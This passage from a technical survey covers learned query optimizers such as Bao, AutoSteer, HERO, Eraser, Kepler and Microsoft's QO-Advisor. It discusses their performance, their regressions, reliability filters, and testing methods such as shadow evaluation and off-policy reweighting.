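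Bao cut cost and total time by almost 50% compared with PostgreSQL, and by about 20% compared with a commercial database. In an earlier version of *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) report that for IMDb on the largest machine, the cost fell from $4.60 to $2.20, including the rental of a graphics processor for training, and the time fell from over six hours to just over three.

Most of the gain came from slow queries. On one machine, the 99th-percentile query time for IMDb fell from 130 seconds to under 20, while the median improved by less than 5%. Bao was slightly slower on the fastest fifth of the IMDb queries, taking 4.5 minutes against PostgreSQL's 4.2, because it plans each query many times. It kept its longest planning time to 230 milliseconds, against PostgreSQL's 140, by planning under all the hint sets in parallel. When the database fitted in memory and four queries ran at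 once, the processors were already busy, and the extra planning outweighed the gains.

To look for regressions, the researchers trained Bao on the IMDb workload, excluding the 113 Join Order Benchmark queries, and then tested it on those queries. Three queries got slower, each by less than 3 seconds, and ten got faster by more than 20 seconds. But adding 2.5 seconds to the median IMDb query, which takes 0.28 seconds, would make it about ten times slower. The results were much less favorable in later comparisons, which gave Bao far fewer training queries.

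The method carries over to other databases if they offer suitable hints. Negi, Interlandi and colleagues (2021), in *Steering Query Optimizers*, adapted it to Microsoft's SCOPE and found average time savings of 7–30%. *Applying Bao to distributed systems* reports that Bao cut costs by over 25% on Vertica but only about 10% on Azure Synapse and Amazon Redshift. The paper attributes the gap mainly to how much control each system allows, since Redshift appeared to offer just two usable hints.

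### Correct answers, but no limit on time

The argument for hinting's safety is that every hinted plan returns the correct answer and the old optimizer still builds the plan, so bad plans should be rarer than when a model builds plans from scratch. Yi, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization*, similarly argue that a plan a traditional optimizer builds under a hint is much more likely to be reasonable than one from a finer-grained method.

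The premise that hints don't change a query's answer is the strongest. *Making Learned Query Optimization Practical* (Markl, 2022) attributes an optimizer's freedom to choose among plans to the algebraic laws that govern its operations. For example, joining films to actors and then to studios gives the same rows as joining films to studios first. But Marcus and colleagues assume that all hints lead to equivalent plans, and designers have to make sure that this holds. Some rules in SCOPE, for instance, must stay on for a plan to be valid, so they can't serve as hints. Azure Synapse offered few hints, so the researchers created more by storing some tables in two versions and pointing each query to one of them. The answers were correct only if both versions held the same data.

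A guarantee of correct results doesn't limit the running time. Under the wrong hint, query 24b takes almost 50 times as long to return the right rows. In *HERO*, Zinchenko and Iazov (2024) ran the queries of three benchmarks under every combination of their hints and found that a wrong choice could significantly slow virtually any query. Bao can't do worse than the slowest of its 48 plans, but finding out how slow that is requires running them all. Correct results don't protect other users either, because a plan that finishes sooner by using much more memory can leave other queries short of it.

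The old optimizer still builds every plan, but with the same faulty row counts and fewer options. In query 25a, underestimates lead the optimizer to choose a nested loop with an index. Zinchenko and Iazov found that banning the nested loop produced a hash join that was also inefficient, because the database was distributing data among 64 threads. The hash join became fast only when they also reduced the number of threads.

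Hints can also change parts of a plan that they don't directly control. Bao applies a hint to the whole query, so it can't ban a harmful loop join in one place and keep a useful one elsewhere. None of its hints concern the order of joins, yet they changed that order in 2,110 of the 5,000 IMDb queries, including 472 of the 500 that improved most. Engineers with long experience of the optimizer's usual plans can therefore only partly predict how it performs under hints.

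The evidence that hinting makes bad plans rarer is mixed. Early in training, the network's typical error peaked at 300%, yet Bao still avoided catastrophic plans. In one of the 2020 tests, PostgreSQL chose several plans that needed over 720 seconds of processor time, while Bao never chose one that needed more than 30. But Anneser, Tatbul and colleagues (2023) examined three queries in detail in *AutoSteer* and found that most hint sets made PostgreSQL's plan worse. A hint picked at random would usually do harm, so hinting's safety depends heavily on the model that picks the hints.

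Marcus and colleagues also tested Bao with terrible options. They added a hint set that always produced cross joins, which pair every row of one table with every row of another, and made plans 100 times slower than the best. Bao chose it only once in the two-hour test. Another added hint set gave the best plan for an hour and then switched to cross joins. Bao used it for over 95% of queries in the first hour and quickly dropped it afterwards. But cross joins are easy to recognize in a plan, and Bao had to run at least one to learn to avoid them. These results are good for a workload's total time, but they don't help the user whose query ran with a cross join.

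### Finding hint sets automatically

Experts chose Bao's 48 hint sets by hand, which requires deep knowledge of PostgreSQL. Other systems have many more switches. SCOPE, for example, has 256 rules for rewriting plans, which gives 2^256 possible combinations. Anneser and colleagues built AutoSteer, an extension of Bao, to find useful combinations automatically.

AutoSteer first switches off one rule at a time and checks whether the plan for a query changes. The rules that change the plan form the query's "span". PrestoDB, a database engine used at Meta, has 170 rules, but at most 20 affected any query in the Join Order Benchmark. AutoSteer then tests each rule in the span separately and combines only those that help.

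In the paper's example, a query takes 60 seconds by default. Switching off rule 1 cuts this to 45 seconds, and switching off rule 6 cuts it to 40. Switching off rule 3 raises it to 65 and rule 9 to 90, so AutoSteer drops those two. Switching off rules 1 and 6 together gives 30 seconds. Also switching off rule 10, which only takes effect once another rule is off, raises the time to 50, so AutoSteer switches off only rules 1 and 6. During training, AutoSteer measures these times by running the plans. After training, a neural network like Bao's predicts them.

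On PostgreSQL, AutoSteer's hints were as good as those from Bao's hand-picked sets for 99 of 137 queries, better for 23 and worse for 15. On eight queries, AutoSteer's search improved performance by 49% after about 90 minutes of trials, while testing 2,000 random hint sets took over three days and improved it by 50%.

This search misses combinations whose parts don't help separately. If switching off rules 3 and 9 together had cut the example query to 10 seconds, AutoSteer would have missed that combination. Zinchenko and Iazov confirmed that such a search sometimes overlooks highly effective hints. Microsoft's QO-Advisor is more restrictive, changing only one rule at a time. LimeQO, by Yi and colleagues, predicts which hints are worth testing offline.

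Anneser and colleagues also tested AutoSteer with a single hint on more than 3,000 daily dashboard queries at Meta. It cut 99th-percentile latency by about 20%, but a few queries became around 10 minutes slower. They call these regressions negligible because a dashboard is only useful once most of its queries have finished, so the slowest ones determine the wait. That is reasonable for this dashboard, but it would not be for a service in which a different person waits for each query.

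### Giving no hint when the evidence is thin

HERO tries to avoid regressions by giving hints only for queries that resemble ones it has already measured. Zinchenko and Iazov argue that a single neural network can't do this reliably. Queries 6b and 6d, for instance, have the same default plan and both take about 14 seconds. The same hint cuts 6b to 9 seconds but makes 6d time out. Hinted plans with the same structure can be just as misleading.

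HERO replaces the network with a store of past plans. For each default plan, it records which hints the researchers tried, what plans resulted and how much time they saved. When a new query arrives, the optimizer plans it without hints, and HERO looks for a stored default plan with the same structure and similar statistics. If it finds one, the optimizer plans the query again with the hints that helped before. HERO then checks that the new plan resembles the one those hints produced earlier. If either match is too distant, HERO gives no hint and the query runs as usual.

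The researchers compared HERO with neural networks similar to Bao's and AutoSteer's on the openGauss database. The table shows the best-performing type of network, which used a search method borrowed from HERO. Time saved accounts for the time spent choosing a plan, and negative figures mean the workload got slower.

| Test queries | Time saved, HERO | Regressed, HERO | Time saved, network | Regressed, network |
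|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seen in training | 64.6% | 0% | 56.2% | 2.7% |
| New, but with familiar plan structures | 15.8% | 4.2% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| New, chosen at random | 4.8% | 0% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Slow, after training on fast ones | 0% | 0% | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Fast, after training on slow ones | 0% | 0% | −1.8% | 21.2% |

The first row is an easy test for HERO because HERO had already stored measurements for those queries. On new queries, it was much safer than the network but gained less, and in the last two rows it gained nothing. Its checks also failed in the second row, where 4.2% of queries regressed and the same share hit the time limit. These regressions were severe and occurred on queries that resembled earlier ones, so a similar plan is evidence that a hint will work but doesn't guarantee it.

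A version that imitated Bao by searching every combination regressed on 10.6% of queries, even after training on all of them. Its plans achieved 98% of the possible saving in execution time, but the whole workload took 18% longer than with no hints. Much of the lost time came from planning, since there were 384 combinations to search per query, against 48 in Bao.

### Fewer options, easier repairs

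Restricting the model to hints rules out some good plans. On a stable workload, Neo, which can build any valid plan, overtook Bao after 65 hours of training and performed 15% better after 200 hours. When the workload kept changing, Neo did not overtake Bao during the 72-hour test. More options take longer to learn, and letting Bao choose a hint set separately for every group of tables in a 10-table query would raise its options from 48 to 48 × 2^10 = 49,152.

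How much performance an operator loses by restricting the model's options depends on which options remain. Five of Bao's 48 hint sets accounted for 93% of its improvement over PostgreSQL on IMDb. But adding control over the number of threads, as HERO does, raised the best possible speedup on the Join Order Benchmark from 2 times to 3 times. When several hint sets produce the same plan, Vasilenko and colleagues' system uses the one that disables the fewest operations, which leaves the optimizer more freedom if the data later change.

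In return, hinting makes mistakes easier to find and fix. Bao's decision is a short instruction that an engineer can read. In one sample output, it recommends switching off nested loops and predicts a saving of 43 seconds. If a query runs slowly, the engineer can check which hint Bao chose, inspect the resulting plan with ordinary database tools and turn Bao off for that query. Marcus and colleagues also propose exception rules that forbid a particular hint, although they never needed one in their experiments. In Bao's advisor mode, PostgreSQL plans every query as usual and Bao only makes recommendations, which a person can test before applying them. With HERO, an engineer can disable the stored records for one default plan and keep the rest.

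These repairs have limits. The hint shows what Bao changed but not why the network predicted it would help, so an engineer can't easily tell which other queries are at risk. Someone also has to notice a slow query before writing an exception rule for it, so the rule comes too late for the first user affected.

Engineers can also use what a model finds to improve the old optimizer. In PrestoDB, AutoSteer's most useful hint switched off a rule that calculates values for joins in advance. The rule helps with large tables but wastes time on small ones, so Anneser and colleagues wrote a heuristic that turns it on or off based on the predicted input size. This resolved most of the regressions they had seen in Meta's dashboard workload. The heuristic still depends on a size estimate that may be wrong, but it runs without a neural network.

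## Predicting which decisions to distrust before they run

HERO gives a hint only when a query closely resembles one it has already measured. A broader version of this safeguard adds a second model that estimates how reliable the learned controller is on each decision, and the system falls back to the baseline when the estimate is low. This suits query optimizers well because the old optimizer can usually supply a plan within a fraction of a second, which lets the system drop a doubtful plan before any user has waited for it.

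*Learned Query Optimizer* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes checks made before execution from methods that update a model after the data or queries change. An update helps with later queries, while a check can also protect the current one.

The second model needs an easier task than the first. If it could predict the exact error in each time estimate, it could correct them all, but Weng and colleagues consider that as hard as predicting the times themselves. Their system, Eraser, instead sorts plans into groups and evaluates how well the learned optimizer does on each group.

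### Eraser's two stages

Eraser runs on top of an existing learned optimizer. It receives the optimizer's candidate plans along with the plan PostgreSQL would have used, removes the risky candidates in two stages, and chooses from the rest.

Eraser's first stage looks for plans with features absent from the learned optimizer's training data. It describes each plan by its types of join and table read, the tables it joins, the range of values each filter allows, and its overall shape. A filter on films from before 1950 would be an unseen value if every training query covered only later films. The optimizer might still predict the running times of such plans accurately, so Eraser checks. It generates queries with one unseen value and otherwise familiar features, runs them, and compares the predicted times with the real ones. If the average error is too high, Eraser discards every plan with that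 value, even those with other unseen values.

Eraser keeps the work manageable by testing one value at a time. Five features with ten unseen values each have 50 values to test but 100,000 combinations. Eraser also groups neighboring values, such as adjacent years, and needed only 200 generated queries per benchmark. It caps each error at 200% before averaging, which makes the average more stable but hides the size of the errors most likely to cause a severe regression.

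The second stage handles the plans that remain. A model can predict badly even on familiar plans, so Eraser uses decision trees, which ask a series of simple questions about a plan's features, to divide the plans into groups. For each past plan in a group, it calculates

reliability = predicted time / actual time

and finds the range from the lowest value to the highest. In a group with reliabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, the model consistently predicts about half the true time. Eraser can correct for this by dividing a prediction of 10 seconds by 0.5 to get 20. If the reliabilities run from 0.1 to 2, no single correction works, so Eraser discards the plan. A model that is always wrong in the same way is therefore still useful.

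Some learned optimizers only predict which of two plans is faster. For these, Eraser measures how often the model correctly ranked past pairs from the same groups, and ignores the model's prediction if that share is too low. If a plan has a shape that Eraser has no tree for, the operator can set Eraser to skip the plan to avoid the risk or accept it for the possible gain.

### Results on PostgreSQL and Spark

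Weng and colleagues tested Eraser with three learned optimizers: Lero, HybridQO, and a version of PerfGuard that chose among Lero's plans. Lero scales PostgreSQL's row estimates up and down to get several plans, then learns to compare them in pairs. The table shows the average time per query after each optimizer had trained on a quarter of the training data.

| Optimizer | Film data, alone | Film data, with Eraser | Stack Exchange data, alone | Stack Exchange data, with Eraser |
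|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lero | 7.8 s | 4.2 s | 13.4 s | 12.2 s |
| HybridQO | 5.9 s | 4.1 s | 12.9 s | 11.3 s |
| PerfGuard | 4.7 s | 4.2 s | 19.8 s | 12.2 s |

On a third benchmark, the business queries of TPC-H, Eraser changed the averages by less than 1%. Whenever a learned optimizer was slower than PostgreSQL overall, Eraser made it as fast or slightly faster. All three learned optimizers ended up with similar times on the film data, which suggests that Eraser achieved this largely by returning decisions to the baseline. The checks added at most 24 milliseconds per query. Eraser also eliminated most of the regressions on Spark, which spreads each query over many machines.

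*RELOAD* groups Eraser with LOGER because both deliberately narrow the choice of plans. Narrowing alone is weak protection, since LOGER still regressed on most queries in *RELOAD*'s comparison. Eraser also tests where the model's predictions are wrong.

The results for severe regressions are less reassuring. With the full training data, Lero was faster than PostgreSQL overall, and Eraser filtered out only 28 plans, compared with 54 to 59 when Lero had less data. Eraser kept every plan that more than doubled a query's running time. It accepts or rejects plans in whole groups, and Weng and colleagues explain that rejecting the slow ones could also have removed others that saved a lot of time. Doubling isn't always severe, since few users would notice a query going from 50 milliseconds to 150, but Eraser kept these plans because of the gains elsewhere in their groups, whether or not the slowdowns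 mattered.

### Regression removed against benefit lost

This follows from Eraser's objective, which is to minimize

R′ − R + λ(B − B′)

R and B are the workload's total regression and total benefit without the filter, and R′ and B′ are the same totals with it. R′ − R is negative when the filter reduces regression, B − B′ is the benefit lost by filtering, and λ is the weight on that loss.

Suppose a strict filter removes 90 seconds of regression and loses 60 seconds of benefit, while a lenient one removes 60 seconds and loses 10.

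| Filter | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −90 + 0.8 × 60 = −42 | −90 + 0.2 × 60 = −78 |
| Lenient | −60 + 0.8 × 10 = −52 | −60 + 0.2 × 10 = −58 |

The strict filter removes 30 more seconds of regression than the lenient filter, but it also loses 50 more seconds of benefit. The choice between them therefore switches at λ = 30/50 = 0.6, so the lenient filter is better at λ = 0.8 and the strict filter is better at λ = 0.2.

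At λ = 1, the score is the change in the workload's total running time. Weng and colleagues chose a nearby value, 0.8, because it gave the lowest overall running time. When they raised λ from 0.2 to 1.8, more queries regressed, as expected from the formula.

A sum of seconds is a reasonable target for an operator who pays for computing time, but a poor one when a single failure can do serious harm. One query that loses 60 seconds adds as much to R′ as 60 queries that lose one second each. If a website cancels queries after 30 seconds, the 60-second loss causes a failed request, while the one-second losses only make 60 requests slightly slower. Lowering λ doesn't fix this, because it changes the weight of regression relative to benefit, and every second of regression still counts the same.

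One alternative is to square each loss, as Bao's regret does. Another is to reject any filter that leaves a query more than, say, 10 times slower, and compare the scores of the rest. This strict limit better fits the concern about severe regressions but is difficult to verify. If 1,000 test queries show no such slowdown, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 queries in a workload of 10,000.

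### Predicting the difference between two plans

PerfGuard, which Ammerlaan and colleagues built for Microsoft's SCOPE, directly predicts whether a job's new plan will be slower than its old one, rather than estimating how reliable a learned component is. Producing both plans takes very little compute compared with running the job, so PerfGuard can compare them for a large number of jobs.

Comparing two plans for the same job is easier than predicting how long either will take. If the new plan no longer moves data between machines at some point, for example, it will probably be faster, whatever the total cost. PerfGuard's main model, PlanDiff, is a neural network that matches up the operations in the two plans and takes account of their positions. It learns from flighting, Microsoft's term for re-running real jobs in a test environment under old and new settings. It predicts

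Δ = (c − c′) / (c + c′)

where c is the job's cost under the old plan and c′ its cost under the new one. Δ runs from −1 to 1, and negative values are regressions. A job that takes twice as long scores (1 − 2) / (1 + 2) = −0.33.

The researchers used 4,000 SCOPE jobs, each run with and without learned row counts, and held back a fifth for testing. PlanDiff's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. That error is large because most jobs barely changed, and about 15% of the test jobs had a true value within 0.01 of zero. For a job with no real change, an error of 0.11 can mean predicting a slowdown of about 25%. When predicting only whether a job would get faster or slower, the researchers' models were right 50–58% of the time, little better than chance.

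The scale also compresses severe regressions. A tenfold slowdown scores −0.82 and a hundredfold one −0.98, a gap not much larger than the average error. Training therefore penalizes the model only slightly for confusing a bad regression with a disastrous one.

PerfGuard is more useful for deciding which jobs to test. Jobs with a predicted regression keep the old settings, and engineers test some of those with a predicted improvement. Ammerlaan and colleagues put incorrect selections at about 20%. They recommend testing 60% of the jobs as a starting point, which saved 30% of the testing cost with a false-positive rate of about 5%, where a false positive is a job that was predicted to improve but got slower. On Spark, the best model correctly predicted 21 of 30 regressions, so an operator who relied on it alone would have let the other nine through.

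### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

A learned optimizer can also estimate its own uncertainty. HybridQO does this with an ensemble, a set of models that each predict a plan's runtime. It discards plans on which the predictions vary widely, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest average. For example, it would keep a plan with predictions of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds but discard one with predictions of 1, 3, 9 and 20 seconds.

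This works only if the models disagree when they are wrong. Weng and colleagues found that HybridQO was much slower than PostgreSQL on the film data until it had seen all the training data, and they say ensembles also often reject good plans. HybridQO did better in tests by Lehmann and colleagues, matching PostgreSQL on the hardest splits. Ammerlaan and colleagues also tried combining their models, but the combinations saved less testing cost than PlanDiff alone. Their tree-based models' predictions were highly correlated, so agreement among them added little evidence.

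They also trained models to predict a range for Δ instead of a single number. The ranges contained about 85% of the true values but were typically about 0.25 wide. A range from −0.10 to 0.15, for example, means anything from a 22% slowdown to a 26% saving, which is too wide to decide whether to use the new plan.

*Reqo* (2025) lists several other techniques. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution of possible values for each weight instead of a single value. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A network can also learn to predict a spread along with the average. Kamali, Kantere and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Plan Evaluation based on Approximate Probabilistic Machine Learning*, use such estimates to choose plans by both cost and risk. An optimizer could then prefer a plan that takes 10 seconds, give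 or take one, to a plan that takes 8, give or take 20. *Reqo* argues that such models usually don't learn from comparisons between plans, so their training doesn't teach them how much the risk should count.

The most encouraging results come from a narrower problem, queries that an application runs repeatedly with different values, such as a search for films by year. *Kepler* (Doshi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model for each query template, using measured running times. It calculates its confidence from how far a new input lies from the training data, and falls back to PostgreSQL when confidence is below 0.9. The researchers chose this method over an ensemble because training and running five models, for example, takes five times as much computation.

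One test of whether Kepler recognizes unfamiliar inputs withheld some Stack Exchange sites, accounting for up to 20% of the queries, from one model's training data. Without the fallback, 23.8% of the test queries became at least 10% slower, and the total time was 28% longer than PostgreSQL's. With the fallback, only 0.2% regressed, and the total time was almost equal to PostgreSQL's. A second test withheld the latest 20% of dates. There the fallback cut regressions from 3.3% to 0.1%, while the speedup fell only from 1.87 times to 1.82 times.

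These tests covered a single template. Kepler also assumes that the database's settings and data change slowly, and collecting its training data took an average of 39 days of processor time per template. Kepler is a good option for a query that runs constantly, but it can't help with a new one.

### Guarantees with conditions

In *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025) use a statistical method that, unlike confidence scores, guarantees a particular error rate under certain conditions. They run a set of calibration plans and record how far each predicted time was from the actual time. With 99 calibration plans and a target of 90%, the bound C is the 90th smallest error. If C is 40 seconds and the model predicts 60 seconds for a new plan, the range is 20 to 100 seconds. Ranges built this way have at least a 90% chance of containing the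 actual time.

Because Balsa builds its plans step by step, the method can check a plan before it is complete. If the plan looks likely to exceed a time limit, the system discards it and PostgreSQL plans the query instead. In the experiments, this saved a total of 12 seconds over seven queries.

A stronger guarantee needs more calibration plans. If the acceptable chance of error is δ, the minimum number is

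K = (1 − δ) / δ

which gives 9 plans for a 90% guarantee but 999 for 99.9%. The guarantee is also an average over all queries. A 90% bound could hold for every common query and fail for every query of a rare type, provided that type makes up no more than a tenth of the workload. And it limits running time without comparing it to the baseline, so a plan can meet a limit of 750 milliseconds even if PostgreSQL would have taken 10.

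The calculation also assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration plans. Liu and colleagues offer an adjusted version for changed workloads, but it needs an estimate of how large the change is. If the error distribution shifts by 5 percentage points, a 90% guarantee requires roughly the 95% bound from the old errors. At 10 points, the old errors can't provide a useful 90% bound. Estimating the shift requires measured running times from the new workload, so the first queries after a sudden change have the least protection.

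### When the checker fails too

The main objection to all these methods is that the second model may fail on the same unfamiliar cases as the first. Suppose a learned optimizer would severely slow 10 queries in 10,000, and a checker catches 90% of bad plans in tests. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the optimizer's mistakes, about one of the ten gets through. But if eight of the ten belong to a type of query absent from both models' training data, the checker might miss all eight, and the test results would not have revealed this risk.

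Weng and colleagues designed Eraser partly to avoid this. The 200 generated queries cover values outside the optimizer's training data, so Eraser has evidence about cases the optimizer never saw. Eraser's features also don't depend on the optimizer's features. Weng and colleagues chose decision trees over a deep neural network because a second network could add unpredictable errors of its own.

Their experiments partly support this design. With Lero trained on a quarter of the film data, the first stage alone removed 68% of the regression and the second alone removed 57%. If the two stages' misses were independent, using both would leave about 14% of the regression (0.32 × 0.43). Only 4% remained, so each stage tended to catch what the other missed. However, the researchers generated the training and test queries from the same templates, so the results don't show how Eraser would handle a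 new kind of query. Testing unseen values one at a time also can't reveal errors that arise only when two of them occur together.

Kepler's results are stronger evidence against the objection, because its confidence score comes from the same network that picks the plan, yet the score caught nearly all the regressions on withheld data. A model can evidently detect that some inputs are unfamiliar even when it can't predict them well. It is therefore sensible to fall back whenever an input looks unfamiliar, and an operator worried about severe regressions should have Eraser skip plans with unknown shapes.

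The objection is more convincing for cases that look familiar but have changed. HERO's regressions, for instance, occurred on queries that resembled ones it had measured. Weng and colleagues tested Eraser on a database that doubled in size during the experiment, and it still removed regressions. They credit this to its features, which don't depend on how the data are distributed. But that also means a plan has the same features before and after a table doubles. If the growth makes the plan slow, Eraser can learn this only from running times it collects afterwards.

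## Shadow evaluation and tests before release

Reliability filters predict which plans will go wrong. An operator can also test a learned controller before users depend on it. The operator can log what the controller would have done, re-run real jobs on a copy of the system, reweight past logs to estimate the controller's results, or let the controller handle a small share of live work. Logging and re-running are forms of shadow evaluation because they use real tasks without affecting live results.

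### What each test can observe

Logging a decision without acting on it adds little overhead. The learned optimizer receives each live query and records the plan it would choose, while the database runs the baseline's plan. Bao's advisor mode works much like this. The log shows how long the learned optimizer takes to decide, whether it crashes and how often it disagrees with the baseline. If the two agree on 99 queries in 100, only the remaining query can get a worse plan, though the extra planning time could slow all of them.

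AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar test for machine-learning models. Only the production model's responses reach the application, and the operator can log the new model's responses for comparison. The log is enough when the correct answer becomes known whichever model's response was used, as with a forecast of tomorrow's demand. But the operator can't learn from a log how long a plan would have taken if it never ran.

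Engineers can test a candidate by running it alongside the current version. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes sending the same live traffic to both and collecting the candidate's responses without returning them to users. Diffy, a popular tool, then looks for differences between the two sets of responses. Two correct plans for the same query return the same rows, so engineers testing a query optimizer have to compare running times instead.

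In *AIM*, Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026) describe how Meta builds candidate indexes on a clone of a database and checks that the optimizer uses them efficiently before creating them in production. They call this a "no regression" guarantee, although their formal definition lets the cost of each query rise by a chosen fraction. In *pMVX*, Singh, Federmeyer and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to operating systems by running identical workloads on isolated copies of Linux, each with a different scheduler (the component that decides which program runs next). Choosing the scheduler that had done best on similar work improved performance by 20–30% on workloads that depend heavily on scheduling.

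Testing on a copy can still give misleading results. Google warns in *Canarying Releases* that if the copy and the live system share a cache, each may find data the other has just loaded, which makes both look faster than they are. The test must also not trigger real actions. Google gives the example of artificial traffic to a billing system, which might start charging customers' credit cards. Running every job twice also takes at least twice the computing capacity, or much more if the new plans are slow.

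A limited live trial, which engineers call a canary, exposes some users to the new version. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. A live trial can reveal problems that a copy misses, including ones that appear only under real peak load. However, each query runs under only one version, so engineers must compare two groups of queries rather than two runs of the same query. Google considers comparing results before and after a full switch risky because usage changes over time, for example between a weekend and a Monday. The canary and control groups can also affect each other. If they share a database, a bad canary may slow both groups and hide the difference.

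A small trial can miss rare failures. Suppose a learned optimizer would severely slow 10 of a day's 10,000 queries, and the trial uses it for a random 5% of that day's queries. Each of the 10 has a 95% chance of staying out of the trial, so there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the trial includes none of them.

### Reweighting past logs

Reweighting needs no new runs. It uses a log in which the old controller sometimes chose at random, and counts each result more or less depending on how often the new controller would have made the same choice. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which in plain notation is

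estimate = (1/N) × sum of [new(a | x) / old(a | x)] × r, over N logged decisions

Here x is the situation, a is the action the old controller took, and r is the result. The terms old(a | x) and new(a | x) are the probabilities that the old and new controllers take that action in that situation. If the new controller is ten times as likely as the old one to take an action in a given situation, each logged result of that action in that situation counts ten times.

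Suppose the old controller used hint A for 99% of queries and hint B for 1%, and the new controller would always use B. To estimate how often B causes a severe regression, set r to 1 for a severe regression and 0 otherwise. Each logged query with hint B has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, and each query with hint A has a weight of zero. If B causes a severe regression in one query in 1,000, a log of 10,000 queries has about 100 with hint B, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them regressed, which would make the estimate zero. If one did regress, the estimate is 100 / 10,000 = 1%, which is ten times too high.

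The estimate is correct on average, but it is almost never close to the truth. When the new controller always picks the same action, its typical error relative to the true rate is roughly

1 / √(N × q × p)

where q is the probability that the old controller took that action and p is the rate of severe regressions. To get the error down to 10% in this example, N × 0.01 × 0.001 must equal 100, which requires 10 million logged queries.

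Simulations by Douglas and colleagues show how much the accuracy of such estimates depends on the old controller's choices. They estimated how well a new recommendation system would do if it used only ten of 10,000 possible recommendations. When the old system chose uniformly at random, a log of 1,000 results often gave estimates at the extremes. A log of the same size from a system that favored promising recommendations gave estimates as accurate as those from 100,000 random results.

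The formula also requires that the old controller sometimes took every action the new one might take. Traditional query optimizers usually violate this condition because they pick the plan with the lowest estimated cost rather than choosing at random. If the log contains none of the new controller's plans, the sum is zero. An operator using the formula to estimate the rate of severe regressions would then get a rate of zero, even though the log contains no evidence about how the new controller's plans perform.

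Capping the weights can avoid extreme estimates. With a cap of 20 in the example above, one logged regression would raise the estimate to 0.2% instead of 1%. But the average estimate would fall to 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate, so capping would make the controller look safer than it is. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that reweighting isn't viable in production and notes that it has had little impact there despite its academic popularity.

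*Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* reports some success in using existing logs to evaluate new policies for machine health in Microsoft's cloud, but much less for load balancing and caching. Some machine-health decisions are unusually informative. If a system waits ten minutes for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it, the log also shows what would have happened with a five-minute wait. Load balancing is harder because each decision changes the conditions for later ones. A server that responds quickly when it gets 1% of requests may be slow when it gets all of them, and reweighting old results can't reveal that.

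### How QO-Advisor picks a change to test

Microsoft's QO-Advisor combines several of these methods to steer SCOPE, the company's data-processing system. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first production deployment of a system that steers a query optimizer. QO-Advisor runs once a day, separately from users' jobs, and produces a list of hints for future jobs.

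QO-Advisor handles only recurring jobs, which make up over 60% of the total. A recurring job has the same operations each time but new data and filter values, so a test of today's run can help with next week's. An earlier version tried 1,000 random combinations of rules on each job and test-ran the ten most promising. This took a lot of computation, and when a job slowed down, engineers could hardly tell why. QO-Advisor now changes at most one of the optimizer's 256 rules per job, which makes the change easier to explain and undo.

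For each job, QO-Advisor first finds the span, which is the set of rules that can affect the plan. It then changes at most one of those rules. An average span has about ten rules, which gives 11 options, including no change. Allowing every combination would give 2^10 = 1,024.

A contextual bandit chooses among these options. Like Bao, it bases each choice on information about the case at hand, called the context, and learns only from the results of the options it tries. Bao's context is the query's possible plans, while QO-Advisor's is mainly the job's span, along with facts such as the number of input rows. The reward is

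old estimated cost / new estimated cost

with values above 2 capped so that a few extreme results don't dominate training. If a rule change cuts the estimated cost from 100 to 80, the reward is 1.25. QO-Advisor also collects rewards for randomly chosen changes, which gives the model examples of options it would otherwise avoid.

The bandit learns from estimated costs because running even a small fraction of jobs again would be too expensive at SCOPE's scale. Getting an estimate only requires recompiling the job, which means having the optimizer produce a new plan without running it. This also catches rule changes that leave the optimizer unable to produce a plan. In a test on 3,552 jobs, the bandit's choices performed much better than random ones:

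| Result of recompiling | Random rule change | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimated cost | 10.6% | 34.5% |
| Same estimated cost | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Higher estimated cost | 36.0% | 19.5% |
| Failed to compile | 18.0% | 13.9% |

QO-Advisor drops changes that fail or raise the estimated cost, but a lower estimate is weak evidence that a job will run faster. When the researchers ran 950 jobs with changes that lowered the estimate, they found no real correlation between the estimated saving and the actual change in latency, the time from start to finish. Over 40% of the jobs with large estimated savings got slower.

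The estimates still helped rule out terrible plans. When the researchers picked rules at random instead of using the estimates, some plans took orders of magnitude longer than the baseline, and test runs that normally finished within half a day had not finished after three days.

### Flighting and validation

QO-Advisor then uses flighting to test the remaining changes. This takes more time and computing capacity than any other step, so the system has a fixed budget for it and limits each job to 24 hours. It runs one randomly picked job per template, starting with the jobs that have the lowest estimated costs. If a test fails or times out, the template gets no hint.

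Testing one job per template saves a lot of computing, but a hint that helps the tested job may slow down others from the same template. Zinchenko and Iazov report that queries 6b and 6d had the same default plan, yet the same hint sped one up and made the other time out. QO-Advisor applies a hint that passes to every later job from the template, so it could cause a similar regression if the template's filter values vary as they do between 6b and 6d.

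A single run is also an unreliable measure of speed, so QO-Advisor uses a validation model to decide whether a saving will last. The model is a linear regression that predicts the change in processing time, the total time a job's processes spend computing and transferring data, from the changes in how much data the job reads and writes. These amounts depend less on how busy the machines are than processing time does, so a plan that reads less data will probably still save time next week.

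The researchers trained QO-Advisor's model on test runs from one week and checked it on the next. The system accepts a change only if the model predicts that processing time will fall by at least 10%. In a test on 150 jobs, 85% of the jobs that met this threshold saved at least 10%, and 91% saved some processing time. The other 9% saved nothing or got worse, despite passing every check.

### Savings that vanished a week later

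Zhang and colleagues added validation because early results had not lasted. When they repeated their comparison of old and new settings a week later, more than 40% of the jobs regressed. One job that had been 25% faster in the first week was slower than the baseline in the second.

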